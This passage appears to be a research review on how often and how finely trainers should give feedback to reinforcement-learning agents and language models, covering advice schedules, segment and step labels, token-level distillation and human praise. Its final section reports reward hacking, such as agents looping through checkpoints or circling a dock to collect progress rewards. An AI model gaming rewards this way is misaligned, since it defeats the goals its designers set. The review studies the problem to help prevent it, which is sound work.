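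A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the learner obeys all advice, and the advice is right 75% of the time. If the teacher advises on a quarter of steps, about 28% of attempts will contain no wrong advice (0.9375²⁰). If it advises on every step, only 0.3% will (0.75²⁰). In the table-wiping task, a single wrong action, such as the robot trying to pick something up with its hand already full, could end the attempt with a penalty. A learner can average many unreliable ratings before acting on them, so that their errors cancel out, but it carries out an instruction immediately.

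Learners in these simulations could also ignore some of the advice. When the teacher was often wrong, learners that followed only a quarter of the advice did much better than those that followed all of it. With a perfect teacher, following all of the advice was better, but learners that followed only a quarter still did far better than those with no teacher.

The main weakness of this experiment is that Cruz and colleagues measured reward during training, while the agents were still receiving advice. A learner that obeys a perfect teacher on every step will collect a high reward whether or not it has learned anything. The results show that inaccurate advice lowers reward while an agent is following it, but they don't show how well the agents would have performed alone, or whether frequent accurate advice had left them dependent on it.

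### Should feedback increase or taper off?

If the best feedback frequency changes as an agent improves, a schedule that changes with it should beat any fixed one. Harnack and colleagues tested this on the two-joint KUKA arm. The agents trained alone until the 14th pass through the training targets, then with a feedback probability of 0.5 until the 18th, and with 0.99 after that. At first they learned as fast as agents without a teacher, and later they kept improving like agents with near-constant feedback. Performance dipped briefly when the probability changed, but over the whole run the schedule did better than fixed frequencies.

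This schedule is the reverse of the fading schedules used with people. But Harnack and colleagues designed it after testing fixed frequencies on the same arm and finding that early feedback helped least. The four-joint NAO arm might have needed a fading schedule, since near-constant feedback was best at the start and harmful by the end, but they did not test one there. They suggest frequent feedback late in training as a rule of thumb, although their own NAO results are an exception.

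Late feedback seems to have helped mainly by preventing the decline that followed an early peak. That decline may have been caused by the learning settings, which Harnack and colleagues chose based on only the first 10 or 20 passes through the training set. Another possible cause is capacity loss, in which a neural network gradually becomes less able to adjust to new errors. If the settings were responsible, better ones might prevent the decline without a teacher.

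Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah (2025), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, compared fading out a teacher's guidance with stopping it abruptly. Their agents learned to defend a simulated computer network, and the teacher was an agent with modest training on the same task. In one method, the teacher initially blocked every action except those it recommended. It then either relaxed the restriction in stages or removed it all at once.

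Agents with this teacher performed well from the beginning, but their scores dropped when the blocking ended. The drop shows that they depended on feedback, since their early scores were partly due to the teacher. Fading gave the best balance, with a reward of about 50 at first and a low of about 40 as the teacher withdrew. It made the transition smoother, but Tholl and colleagues did not show that it produced a better agent in the end. In another of their methods, agents got a bonus reward for following the teacher. Neither fading the bonus nor stopping it abruptly was noticeably better than having no teacher, so the schedule can't make much difference when the help itself has little effect.

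Tapering can have a different purpose when the trainer teaches a reward model, a learned stand-in like the one in GUIDE. The method in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, known as R4, collects ratings frequently at the start of training and less often later. Early ratings correct the model's arbitrary initial predictions. The longer gaps later give the agent time to adapt to the updated rewards, so that the next clips the trainer sees are more informative. The agent still receives a predicted reward at every step, even as the trainer gives ratings less often.

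The evidence for this schedule is weak. In simulations with a fixed number of ratings, R4 did about as well in two of three tasks without the taper and without a special rule for choosing which clips to rate. Either feature alone was enough to maintain performance, and using both improved it slightly. Four rival methods given the same features did about the same or worse, so front-loading the ratings may suit R4 but is not a general improvement.

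### Spending a fixed budget

A trainer with limited patience has to decide when to give feedback as well as how much. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied this by giving a trained agent a fixed number of chances, *n*, to tell a learner which action to take. They proposed four rules for when to use them.

| Rule | When the teacher gives advice | What the teacher needs |
|---|---|---|
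| Early advising | In the first *n* situations | Only its own policy |
| Importance advising | In important situations | Its own estimates of each action's value |
| Mistake correcting | In important situations where the learner is about to choose wrongly | The learner's choice, announced in advance |
| Predictive advising | In important situations where it expects the learner to choose wrongly | A model that predicts the learner's choices |

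They define the importance of a situation *s* as the difference between the teacher's highest and lowest estimates of the total reward that could follow:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

A state's importance is the difference between the highest and lowest values the teacher assigns to the available actions. In an empty corridor in Pac-Man, for example, the teacher might value one direction at 2,000 points and the other at 1,990, so the importance is 10. With a ghost approaching from one side, the values might be 2,000 and 1,600, so the importance is 400. A teacher with a threshold of 200 would give advice when the ghost approaches but not in the empty corridor.

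The formula depends heavily on the worst action, so a situation with three good moves and one fatal one counts as important even if the learner already knows to avoid the fatal one. Mistake correcting avoids wasting advice on such cases, but the learner has to announce every action and wait for a response. Torrey and Taylor treat it as an upper bound on what the other rules could achieve. Predictive advising is meant to approximate mistake correcting without the announcements, by training a model on the learner's previous episode.

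The learner's choices are hard to predict because they keep changing, so old examples soon become misleading and recent ones are few. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, Torrey and Taylor's preliminary tests suggested an accuracy of about 50% at best, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three actions.

In both Mountain Car and Pac-Man, the same amount of advice had different effects depending on when the teacher gave it. Harnack and colleagues report that mistake correcting consistently outperformed the other rules in later comparisons. But it would be the hardest for a person to use, because the trainer has to notice the mistake, reverse it and suggest a better action. Harnack and colleagues chose a teacher that only detects and undoes mistakes partly for this reason.

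The learner's initial estimates of each action's value also affect how much it gains from advice. An agent that starts with high estimates will try unexplored actions before it repeats the one its teacher recommended. If the estimates start low, a recommended action that works will stand out, and the agent will soon choose it again. Torrey and Taylor used low initial estimates in all their experiments, and found that learners benefited much more from advice with low estimates than with high ones. A comparison of advice schedules could therefore come out differently if the learner's initial estimates changed, even with the same teacher.

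Even a small amount of early advice can be useful. Moreira, Rivas and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment*, trained a simulated robot arm to sort objects from camera images. Before training, every agent collected 1,000 steps of experience. Some agents chose every action at random, while for others a person or a trained agent chose the last 100. The agents with advice completed the task earlier and made fewer mistakes. No group received the same 100 pieces of advice later, so the study doesn't show whether giving it early made a difference.

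The choice of adviser matters more when advice is limited, and the best performer may not be the best teacher. Cruz and colleagues compared an agent that nearly always took the shortest route through the table-wiping task with one that had explored both routes. During their own training, the first agent had earned an average reward of 0.11 per episode and the second almost exactly zero. But learners advised by the second agent improved faster and collected more reward, presumably because it could still give good advice when they strayed from the shortest route. The comparison used only one teacher of each kind.

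In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) found in Pac-Man that when choosing a teacher, it was important to consider how much a candidate's scores varied relative to their average, as well as the average itself.

### Letting the agent ask

An agent can also request feedback when it needs it. *Interactive teaching strategies for agent training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) proposes that the learner and the teacher decide jointly when advice is worthwhile. A teacher who decides alone has to watch constantly, even if they rarely give advice. If the learner signals when it may need help, the teacher can pay attention only then. Counting messages therefore misses part of a trainer's effort, because watching also takes time.

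Uncertainty is an obvious reason to ask a person for feedback. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, describe a system by Christiano and colleagues in which people choose the better of two clips of behaviour, each one or two seconds long. Several reward models predict the person's choice, and the system asks about the pairs on which their predictions differ most. This approach can work with human feedback on as little as 1% of the agent's actions. As in R4, a learned model supplies the reward for the rest, so the agent receives reward more often than the person gives feedback.

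Even when the models' predictions disagree, a person's answer may not be useful. The models may disagree about behaviour that the agent will soon abandon, or about two clips that the person can't tell apart either. In Li and colleagues' Tetris experiment, showing trainers the agent's uncertainty led them to give more feedback but didn't produce better agents, though the trainers chose when to give feedback, rather than the agent choosing when to ask for it.

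### Rewarding one session in eight

*MemBuilder* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varied how often a language model received a reward for the quality of its work. The model, which had 4 billion parameters, learned to keep notes on long conversations spread over many sessions. After each session, it updated its notes, and another model used them to answer five questions. The reward was the share of correct answers. The note-keeping model had first learned to imitate a stronger one, which brought it to 81.74% on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations. Training with a reward after every session raised this to 84.23%.

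Shen and colleagues then repeated the training with question-based rewards for only a random fraction of sessions. The score fell steadily as the rewards became rarer. When only one session in eight had such a reward, the final score was 80.92%, slightly below its level before reward training. They conclude that sparse rewards can be worse than imitation alone.

The 0.82-point drop below the starting level is too small to support that conclusion firmly. It amounts to about 16 of LoCoMo's 1,986 questions, and each score has a sampling error of nearly one point. The 3.3-point gap between rewarding every session and rewarding one in eight is more convincing, especially because scores fell consistently at the frequencies in between.

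Even so, this gap can't be attributed to frequency alone. All the models trained for the same number of passes through the data, so the model with rewards for one session in eight also received only about an eighth of the question-based feedback in total. In the other seven eighths of its sessions, it was still rewarded for valid formatting and penalized for notes of an unsuitable length. Those properties had little to do with whether the notes were useful, so training on them might explain a decline better than sparse feedback would.

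Separating these explanations would take two more training runs. The first would reward one session in eight but run eight times as long, to equalise the total amount of feedback. The second would skip the unrewarded sessions, so that formatting and length could not dominate the training. If both models still scored below the one rewarded after every session, the case that frequency itself mattered would be much stronger.

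## Is it better to judge each step, a segment or the whole attempt?

Finer feedback helps most when each judgment is only a yes or no, or when the agent almost never succeeds. Otherwise, an agent can sometimes learn nearly as much from one score for a whole attempt as from a score for every step. How much finer feedback helps depends on how hard it is to work out which steps contributed to a good or bad result, a problem called credit assignment.

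An agent can sometimes solve this problem without feedback on single steps if its behaviour varies enough. Suppose each of a robot arm's attempts combines two of three moves, A, B and C, and the trainer scores only the whole attempt. If A and B together earn 2 points, A and C earn 1, and B and C earn 1, then A and B must be worth 1 point each and C nothing. But if the arm always makes A and B together, it can't tell from any number of scores whether each move is worth 1 point or A earned both.

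### Cutting an attempt into segments

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) analysed attempts of *H* steps divided into *m* equal segments, with one piece of feedback at the end of each segment. The agent gets feedback only on the whole attempt when *m* is 1, and on every step when *m* equals *H*. Each step has a hidden reward between −r_max and r_max. They measured learning by regret, the total reward an agent misses during training compared with one that follows the best policy from the start.

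In one version of the problem, the agent receives the sum of the rewards in each segment, plus random noise. The number of segments then makes hardly any difference to the achievable regret. To see why, suppose a better policy earns an extra δ at every step, and each step adds noise with variance 1. Over a segment of *L* steps, the policy's advantage grows to *L*δ, but the variance of the noise grows to *L*. The information in one score is proportional to the squared advantage divided by the variance:

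(Lδ)² / L = Lδ²

An attempt contains *H*/*L* segments, so the total information in its scores is proportional to *H*δ², regardless of segment length. Shorter segments provide more scores, but each score is less informative by the same factor.

Human scores may not behave like this. If a person's scoring error were about the same size for a two-step clip as for a 20-step attempt, a single score for the whole attempt would make it easier to tell which of these two policies was better.

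In the other version, the agent receives only a yes or no for each segment. The probability of a yes is:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *x* is the segment's total reward. Raising the total from 0 to 1 increases the chance of a yes from 50% to 73%. Raising it from 9 to 10 increases the chance only from 99.988% to 99.995%, so the agent would need a huge number of verdicts to detect the improvement. Very bad segments have the same problem, because nearly all of them get a no. Long segments can accumulate large positive or negative totals, so a yes or no on them may carry almost no information.

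Du and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable. On the hardest problems, and with enough training, every algorithm's regret must be at least proportional to a quantity that includes the following term, apart from an arbitrarily small reduction in the exponent:

exp(H·r_max / 2m) · √m

The table gives the value of this term for attempts of 20 steps.

| Segments (m) | Steps in each | r_max = 1 | r_max = 0.25 |
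|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22,026 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 4 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 1 | 7.4 | 5.1 |

With large rewards, replacing one verdict with five reduces the term by a factor of more than 1,300, while going from five to 20 only about halves it. With small rewards, five segments give the lowest value. The term is smallest when *m* equals *H*·r_max, which makes the largest possible total reward for a segment exactly 1. If the segments are any shorter, good and bad ones differ so little that each verdict is close to random.

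These numbers describe a bound on the hardest problems, not how well any agent performed. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations with attempts of 24 steps and an r_max of 0.1. For those settings, the term is lowest at two segments and about twice as high at 24, but the measured regret fell as the number of segments increased. The bound's minimum is therefore not a reliable guide to how many segments an engineer should use. The simulated verdicts also came from the formula above, so the experiment can't show whether people give verdicts in this way.

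Liu, Wang and colleagues extended the theory to problems with too many situations to list, and found the same contrast between sums and yes/no verdicts. Their lower bound requires r_max to be at least 0.5, so it supports the pattern in the table's large-reward column but doesn't apply to the other column.

They also asked whether segments should be equal in length. For yes/no verdicts, their regret bound includes a term for each segment that grows exponentially with the segment's length, so one long segment can contribute more than all the others combined. If r_max is 1, cutting 20 steps into segments of 2, 2, 2 and 14 makes that part of the bound about 45 times as large as cutting them into four segments of 5. Equal segments also did best in their simulations. They leave open whether a better algorithm could benefit from unequal ones.

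The exponential penalty depends on the trainer's standard staying fixed. A trainer who expects more as the agent improves, as people seemed to in the virtual-dog experiment, will keep giving a mixture of yes and no, even for long segments, which is more informative than constant approval. Asking which of two attempts is better has a similar effect, because the answer depends on the difference between them. The theory is therefore a stronger argument against judging whole attempts by a fixed pass mark than against judging them at all.

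### When a final score is enough

Jia and colleagues make the strongest theoretical case for outcome supervision. In Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, the agent learns from recorded attempts, each with only a total score. The method has three stages:

1. Use half of the records to fit a model that assigns a reward to every step, choosing the rewards so that their sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible.
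2. Use this model to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half.
3. Train on the completed records with any algorithm that expects a reward at every step.

This is a larger version of working out the values of moves A, B and C. With high probability, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most proportional to:

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

In this formula, *n* is the number of recorded attempts, |R| is the number of reward models considered, and δ is now the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. *C* measures coverage as the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often the policy takes an action in a situation to how often the records contain that action in that situation.

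Importantly, the result only requires the records to cover single steps. Suppose they show an agent choosing between two actions at each of 20 steps, taking each action half the time, and its choices don't affect which situation comes next. A policy that always takes the first action takes it only twice as often as the agent in the records did, so *C* is 2. But the policy's complete sequence of 20 actions appears in only about one in a million records (1 in 2²⁰). The agent can still learn from outcome supervision here, though this would look hopeless in an analysis that required coverage of complete attempts.

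Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is no harder statistically than process supervision, up to factors that are polynomial in the number of steps. Those factors can still mean that outcome supervision needs much more data. If attempts grow from 10 steps to 100, an engineer would need 1,000 times as many attempts to keep the formula's value constant. The formula gives an upper bound, so the real requirement may be lower.

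### When the final result reveals too little

The assumption that made the last example easy doesn't hold for a language model's reasoning. The model's situation is all the text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same situation. In the 20-step example, the factor of 2 would compound at every step, and *C* itself would reach about a million.

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, analyses this kind of problem. The agent sees only whether the finished work passes or fails, and each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step. If at most a share η of the difference survives each step, then judging step *t* of *H* from final results, with a total error rate of at most ε, requires at least this many attempts:

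n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) · Δ²)

Δ² measures how different the work looks immediately after a good step and after a bad one. To illustrate η, suppose the work is always either on track or off track, and each later step switches it with probability *p*. Then η = (1 − 2*p*)², so η is 0.9 when *p* is about 2.6% and 0.7 when *p* is about 8%. With a Δ² of 0.1 and a million attempts, the agent could judge steps up to about 110 steps before the end if η is 0.9, but only about 32 if η is 0.7.

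Repeated attempts from the same starting point tend to share mistakes, so, like a trainer's correlated scores, they add little. With a correlation of 0.2, 500 attempts are worth only about five independent ones. Checking the work partway through is more effective because a step's effects then need to remain detectable only until the next check. Emadi shows that when every step blurs the difference equally, evenly spaced checks make the hardest-to-judge step as easy to judge as possible. A 300-step task would need at least two intermediate checks if η were 0.9, and at least nine if it were 0.7. A label every *k* steps may therefore be enough, with *k* depending on how quickly later work hides a mistake.

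Early steps are hard to judge from the final result because they hardly affect it. In the example with an η of 0.9, getting a step right 110 steps before the end changes the chance of success by at most about 0.05 percentage points. If only success matters, the agent loses little by ignoring that step, at least for now. In the on-track/off-track example, better later steps would switch the work between the two states less often. Early mistakes would then matter more, but they would also be easier to detect from the final result.

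The two theories are compatible because they make different assumptions. Jia and colleagues assume that the total is a sum of step rewards, and their guarantee is useful only if the records cover the situations that a new policy would meet. Emadi assumes a pass or fail at the end and says that Jia and colleagues' result doesn't apply because coverage gets exponentially worse as the task gets longer. A robot arm that loses a point for each clumsy movement is closer to Jia and colleagues' case, and a long proof is closer to Emadi's.

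If each of the proof's 100 steps has an independent 99% chance of being right, the expected number of correct steps is 99, but the chance that the whole proof is correct is only 37%. So even when every step is labelled, an agent that maximises the sum of its step scores can get nearly all the steps right and still usually fail to produce a correct proof. Emadi suggests rewarding the number of correct steps first, then gradually shifting the reward towards getting all of them right.

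If a program can check the final answer, engineers can produce step feedback without human judges. They have the agent finish the task many times from just before a step and from just after it, then reward the step by the change in success rate. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time from before the step and 40% from after it, the reward is −20 percentage points. This change is the step's advantage, which COACH assumes human feedback represents. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage under any policy is a valid step reward, whereas rewarding each step with the chance of success after it can produce a worse policy.

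### Step labels in language models

The early evidence from language models favoured judging steps. Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) studied labels on individual steps of mathematical solutions. Step labels can reveal faulty reasoning in a solution that reaches the right answer, whereas an outcome label would mark that solution as correct. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) describes Lightman and colleagues' improvement in ranking solutions as dramatic, though collecting step labels takes a great deal of human work.

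Nath and colleagues ran a similar comparison on questions that require several tools, such as a search engine and a calculator. They trained reward models to score a small language model's attempts, then tested how often the highest-scoring of 30 attempts had the right answer. It was right 42.65% of the time with a reward model trained on step labels and 23.89% with one trained on outcome labels. When the attempts came from a better-trained version of the language model, the step-trained reward model reached 60.25%, about 11 points higher than the outcome-trained one.

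That advantage depended heavily on how the step scores were combined into a score for the whole attempt. Using only the highest step score gave the 60.25%. Averaging the scores gave 25.74% and using the lowest gave 23.68%, both far below the outcome-trained model. The highest-scoring step also tended to come late in the attempt, so the successful method may have worked more as an informed judgement of how the attempt was ending than as a check of every step.

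Each step consisted of a thought, a choice of tool and an input for the tool. Labelling these three parts separately, instead of the step as a whole, reduced accuracy from 60.25% to 49.48%. Nath and colleagues suspect that such detailed labels are noisy and too restrictive. This is plausible because GPT-4o, rather than people, produced the training labels. In a separate test, GPT-4o picked a human correction over the faulty step it replaced only about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

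No agent learned from these reward models, so the study shows only that step labels can help choose between finished attempts. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) did train agents, but on a single problem from AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students. Their model initially solved it in 3.9% of attempts. Training raised this to 10.2% with rewards only for correct answers, and to 92.2% with partial credit for five intermediate results.

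The model rarely found the whole solution by chance, so the outcome reward gave it little to learn from. Suppose a solution needs five intermediate results, and the model has a 50% chance of reaching each one once it has the one before. On average, one attempt in 32 will earn an outcome reward, but 16 will earn credit for the first result. The model can learn to reach the first result and then get more practice at the second.

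When Clay and colleagues taught the model the solution beforehand, so that it already succeeded 26.6% of the time, outcome rewards and step rewards worked almost equally well (85.9% and 86.7%). When they instead trained it to avoid the answer, the model earned more partial credit but found no correct solution in 128 attempts with either reward. Step rewards therefore helped most between these extremes, where the model could find parts of the solution but seldom all of it.

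This test was unusually favourable to step rewards, because the judge knew which intermediate results to look for and the researchers tested the model on the problem it had practised. It shows that good step rewards can overcome a shortage of successes, but not how often engineers can write such rewards across thousands of unfamiliar problems.

Another of Clay and colleagues' experiments suggests that some of the advantage researchers attribute to step-level feedback could come from partial credit, which a trainer can give without judging any step separately. A model had to produce a particular film quotation, and its "dense" reward measured how many edits separated its output from the target. The reward was still one number at the end of the attempt, but it gave credit for near misses. It raised one small model's success rate from about 0.5% to nearly 50%, compared with 10% for a yes/no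 reward.

### A teacher for every token

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nobody could label every token by hand, but a stronger model can score them automatically. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer, and a teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token at that point. The score for a token is:

log P(token | teacher) − log P(token | student)

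If the teacher gives a token a 50% chance and the student gave it 5%, the score is about 2.3, and training makes the student more likely to choose that token. A negative score makes it less likely. Scoring each token is the finest feedback a language model can get, with thousands of judgements on a single answer.

Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, compared token scores with outcome rewards for a student with 1.7 billion parameters. Training the student directly with outcome rewards gave 75.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems. They then used the same problems to train a teacher of 8 billion parameters with outcome rewards. The student imitated the teacher's answers, then received token scores on its own answers, and reached 79.3%.

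Denser feedback alone can't explain this improvement. When the teacher had not first trained with outcome rewards, the student reached only 71.5%, although it received just as many token scores. A Llama student with 8 billion parameters showed the same order, reaching 55.4% with a teacher that had not had this training, 59.8% with direct outcome rewards and 62.1% with a teacher that had. The token scores passed on what the teacher knew, and the most useful part of that knowledge came from its earlier training with sparse outcome rewards.

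Sang and colleagues gave both methods the same pool of problems with checkable answers, but not the same amount of computing, because the larger teacher also had to be trained. Their result is most relevant to engineers with few such problems and plenty of computing power. It also suggests using the teacher's feedback first and outcome rewards second. After a student had learned from the teacher on half of the problems, outcome rewards on the other half raised its score from 75.4% to 78.5%, while further training on the first half barely helped.

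The student may not need all those token scores. In *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) let students learn from only one or two tokens in each answer. One version used the tokens with the highest and lowest scores, which were about 0.04% of all tokens for the first teacher-student pair in the table below. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics competitions for two of the nine pairs they tested.

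| Tokens used for training | 1.7-billion student, 30-billion teacher | 4-billion student, 4-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 8.7% | 6.1% |
| One chosen at random | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| Highest and lowest score | 28.9% | 15.4% |
| All | 27.5% | 16.1% |

The competitions have only a few dozen problems each, so the gaps of about one point between supervising two tokens and supervising all of them are too small to show which is better. In all nine pairs, at least one sparse version matched or beat full supervision. That comparison favours the sparse versions somewhat, because Liu, Xu and colleagues tried several of them and could count the best one. The main finding is still that a student can ignore more than 99.9% of its token scores and lose little or nothing.

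Many of the scores may be redundant. If a student makes an early mistake, the teacher still scores thousands of later tokens in an answer that the student may never write again. The student's improvement also didn't always come from copying the teacher more closely. In the first pair, training only on the highest-scoring token left the student less like its teacher than before, yet the student scored 29.0%.

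The method doesn't reduce how much feedback the teacher has to give, because finding the highest and lowest scores requires scoring every token, and choosing a token at random worked much less well.

### What people can judge

How much time finer feedback adds for a human trainer depends on whether watching or deciding takes longer. Suppose someone needs 20 seconds to watch a 20-step attempt and two seconds to give each verdict. Judging the whole attempt once then takes 22 seconds, judging five segments takes 30, and judging every step takes a minute. Five segments take only about a third longer than the whole attempt, which makes segments attractive if people can judge them equally well.

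In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the final answer almost for free, but a person who labels the steps has to follow the whole argument. Outcome supervision can therefore be the better choice even when each step label would teach the agent more, because the same money buys many more outcome labels.

Step labels also take careful work. For the ToolComp benchmark itself, people labelled 1,731 steps across 485 questions. When they marked a step wrong, they had to rewrite it before the model could continue. The research team and three trusted annotators then reviewed every example, and the team rechecked the questions on which four leading models all disagreed with the official answer. Because people fixed each mistake, the labels contain little information about how well the model would have recovered from its own errors.

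Some steps are hard to judge no matter how much effort goes into it. Emadi points out that a step in a proof may look wrong until the reader sees later steps. Nath and colleagues dealt with this by defining a correct step as a reasonable action towards the final answer. Applying that definition requires predicting where the step is leading, and two competent people could easily disagree.

Du and colleagues argue that people find segments easier to judge than single steps or whole attempts because they can concentrate on one piece of behaviour, such as driving through a junction or parking. This seems reasonable, though they give no data for it. But these pieces vary in length, so the segments that make most sense to a driver may not be the equal-length ones that are best according to the theory.

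Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, prefer comparisons of whole attempts because the standard mathematical model of human preferences may be wrong for short clips. Under that model, people favour the clip with more total reward. But someone comparing two clips of a robot arm might prefer the one that ends close to the target, even if the arm has earned no reward yet, because success looks likely. A program that did not account for this expectation would credit the wrong movements. Viewers who see whole attempts do not have to guess how they end.

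This argument concerns how to interpret people's answers and doesn't show that people judge whole attempts more reliably. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their method with simulated preferences, so their test didn't capture the effects of people getting tired or losing track of a long recording. To test reliability directly, researchers could show different groups of people the same recordings as single steps, clips or whole attempts, measure how long they took and how often they agreed, and then train an agent on each group's labels. If every group worked for the same number of hours, the comparison would account for both the extra information in finer labels and the extra effort of producing them.

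## Can frequent rewards teach an agent the wrong goal?

Frequent rewards can teach an agent the wrong goal if it tries to collect as much reward as possible and its trainer rewards progress as well as success. The agent may then earn more by repeating the same progress than by finishing, even if every judgement is sensible. The guidance hypothesis doesn't describe this harm, because the agent does badly while it is still receiving feedback.

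Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention a racing agent that looped endlessly through checkpoints to collect points instead of finishing the race. They trace many such failures to designers who misjudge how small rewards add up. Randløv and Alstrøm described a similar case in 1998. Their agent, which was learning to ride a bicycle, got rewards for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in circles.

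### A robot that never docks

Suppose a robot has to reach a charging dock. Square B is next to the dock, and square A is one step further away. The trainer gives the robot 1 point for stepping from A to B, nothing for stepping back, and 10 points for docking, which ends the episode. From B, the robot can dock immediately, or it can keep stepping back to A and returning. Circling forever is worth:

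γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²)

The discount factor γ, which is the weight on future reward, decides whether this is more than the 10 points for docking.

| Discount factor | Value of circling | Value of docking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | Dock |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 10 | Dock |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 10 | Dock |
| 0.99 | 49.7 | 10 | Circle |
| 1 | Unlimited | 10 | Circle |

The best choice changes at a γ of about 0.951. A bigger prize for docking would raise that threshold, but raising it to 0.99 would require a prize of about 50 points, and no prize could raise it to 1.

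Less frequent praise also raises the threshold γ above which the robot circles instead of docking. If the trainer praised only one approach in ten, and the robot counted silence as zero, circling would be worth a tenth as much on average. The robot would dock at a γ of 0.99 but still circle above about 0.995. This wouldn't work if the robot's rewards came from a model of the trainer learned without the silences, because the model would predict praise for every approach, however rarely the trainer gave it.

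The robot also loops only if docking ends the task. If it instead returned to A after each docking, it would get 11 points every two moves by docking repeatedly and only 1 by circling. Docking would then be the better choice at any discount factor below 1.

### People praise more than they punish

Loops like this arise when praise outweighs punishment along the way, and most trainers do give more praise. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, examined the records of 46 people who had trained agents on Tetris or Mountain Car. Overall, 45 of them had given more praise than punishment, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game had given more praise.

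Knox and Stone then tested what a far-sighted agent would do with such feedback. TAMER, the method that predicts a trainer's judgements, had already learned a reward model from each of the 19 Mountain Car trainers. Knox and Stone had new agents maximise the predicted rewards at 15 discount factors (γ). At a γ of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at 0.99, 18 of them did. As γ rose, the agents collected more reward but got worse at the task, so an engineer who looked only at the reward would have thought they were improving.

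Those trainers had been teaching agents that considered only the next judgement, so they had no reason to avoid loops. In a second experiment, people trained a simulated robot live and could adapt to it. The robot had to cross a grid of 30 squares, and the shortest route took 19 moves. The analysis included 42 trainers, each with an agent whose discount factor (γ) was 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Agents with higher discount factors succeeded less often, and the difference between 0 and 1 was clear (*p* = .0006). Poor planning can't explain this, because the agent updated its estimate for every square about 40 times per move and so came close to maximising the reward it had been given.

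At the end of training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop of behavior with a positive total reward. Some trainers had noticed that praise wasn't working. Most of those whose agents used a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than praise, and one whose agent used a γ of 0.9 remarked that the robot responded only to the punishment key. But half of the trainers who mostly punished still created a loop with a positive total.

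Punishing every move would remove the loops, because the agent would then lose the least reward by ending the episode as soon as possible, whether by reaching the goal or by failing. Knox and Stone tested this kind of task by adding a pit closer to the start than the goal was. When falling into the pit or reaching the goal ended the episode, an agent that planned mostly around its current position did better than one that planned over the whole grid (*p* = .0365). They suspect this was because the weaker planner was worse at finding loops.

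A better remedy is to let the task continue, as Knox and Stone first reported in 2013 in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*. They repeated the live experiment without the pit and sent the robot back to the start whenever it reached the goal. Agents now did about equally well at every discount factor from 0 to 0.99.

The far-sighted agents also seemed to learn where the goal was, not just a route to it. Knox and Stone tested the successfully trained agents with the best path blocked two squares before the goal. Another way there was found by 9 of the 19 agents with a γ of 0.99, 1 of the 14 with a γ of 0.9, and none with a lower γ. This is a drawback of making an agent short-sighted, since its trainer then has to teach it every move.

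But planning over every square is possible only in small tasks. When Knox and Stone used the agent that planned mostly around its current position, the median number of moves before it first reached the goal rose from 70 to 250, even though the task continued. Praise had made familiar squares look better than unexplored ones, so the agent stayed near them. Knox and Stone therefore recommend short-sighted agents for practical applications.

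In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) also found that people taught short-sighted agents relatively well. They proved that a teacher with full knowledge of the learner could teach every agent in the family they studied equally fast, whatever its discount factor. Far-sighted agents are therefore not inherently harder to teach, but they need rewards that people don't naturally give.

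### Praise as a message

People may create loops because they don't think of praise as something to accumulate. An owner who says "good dog" when a dog turns towards the house probably means that it should keep going. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested this by asking people to teach virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. People could respond with anything from a mild shock to a few treats.

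In the first experiment, 39 people judged single steps by 24 dogs. Based on their own ratings of what dogs would like, 36 of the people gave responses that would leave a dog better off after walking at least one loop. One six-step loop through the garden and back earned an average total of +1.20, on a scale where the best response to a single step was +1. People also differed in what they were judging. One group of 15 mostly praised correct steps and punished wrong ones, while another group of 16 praised nearly any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction.

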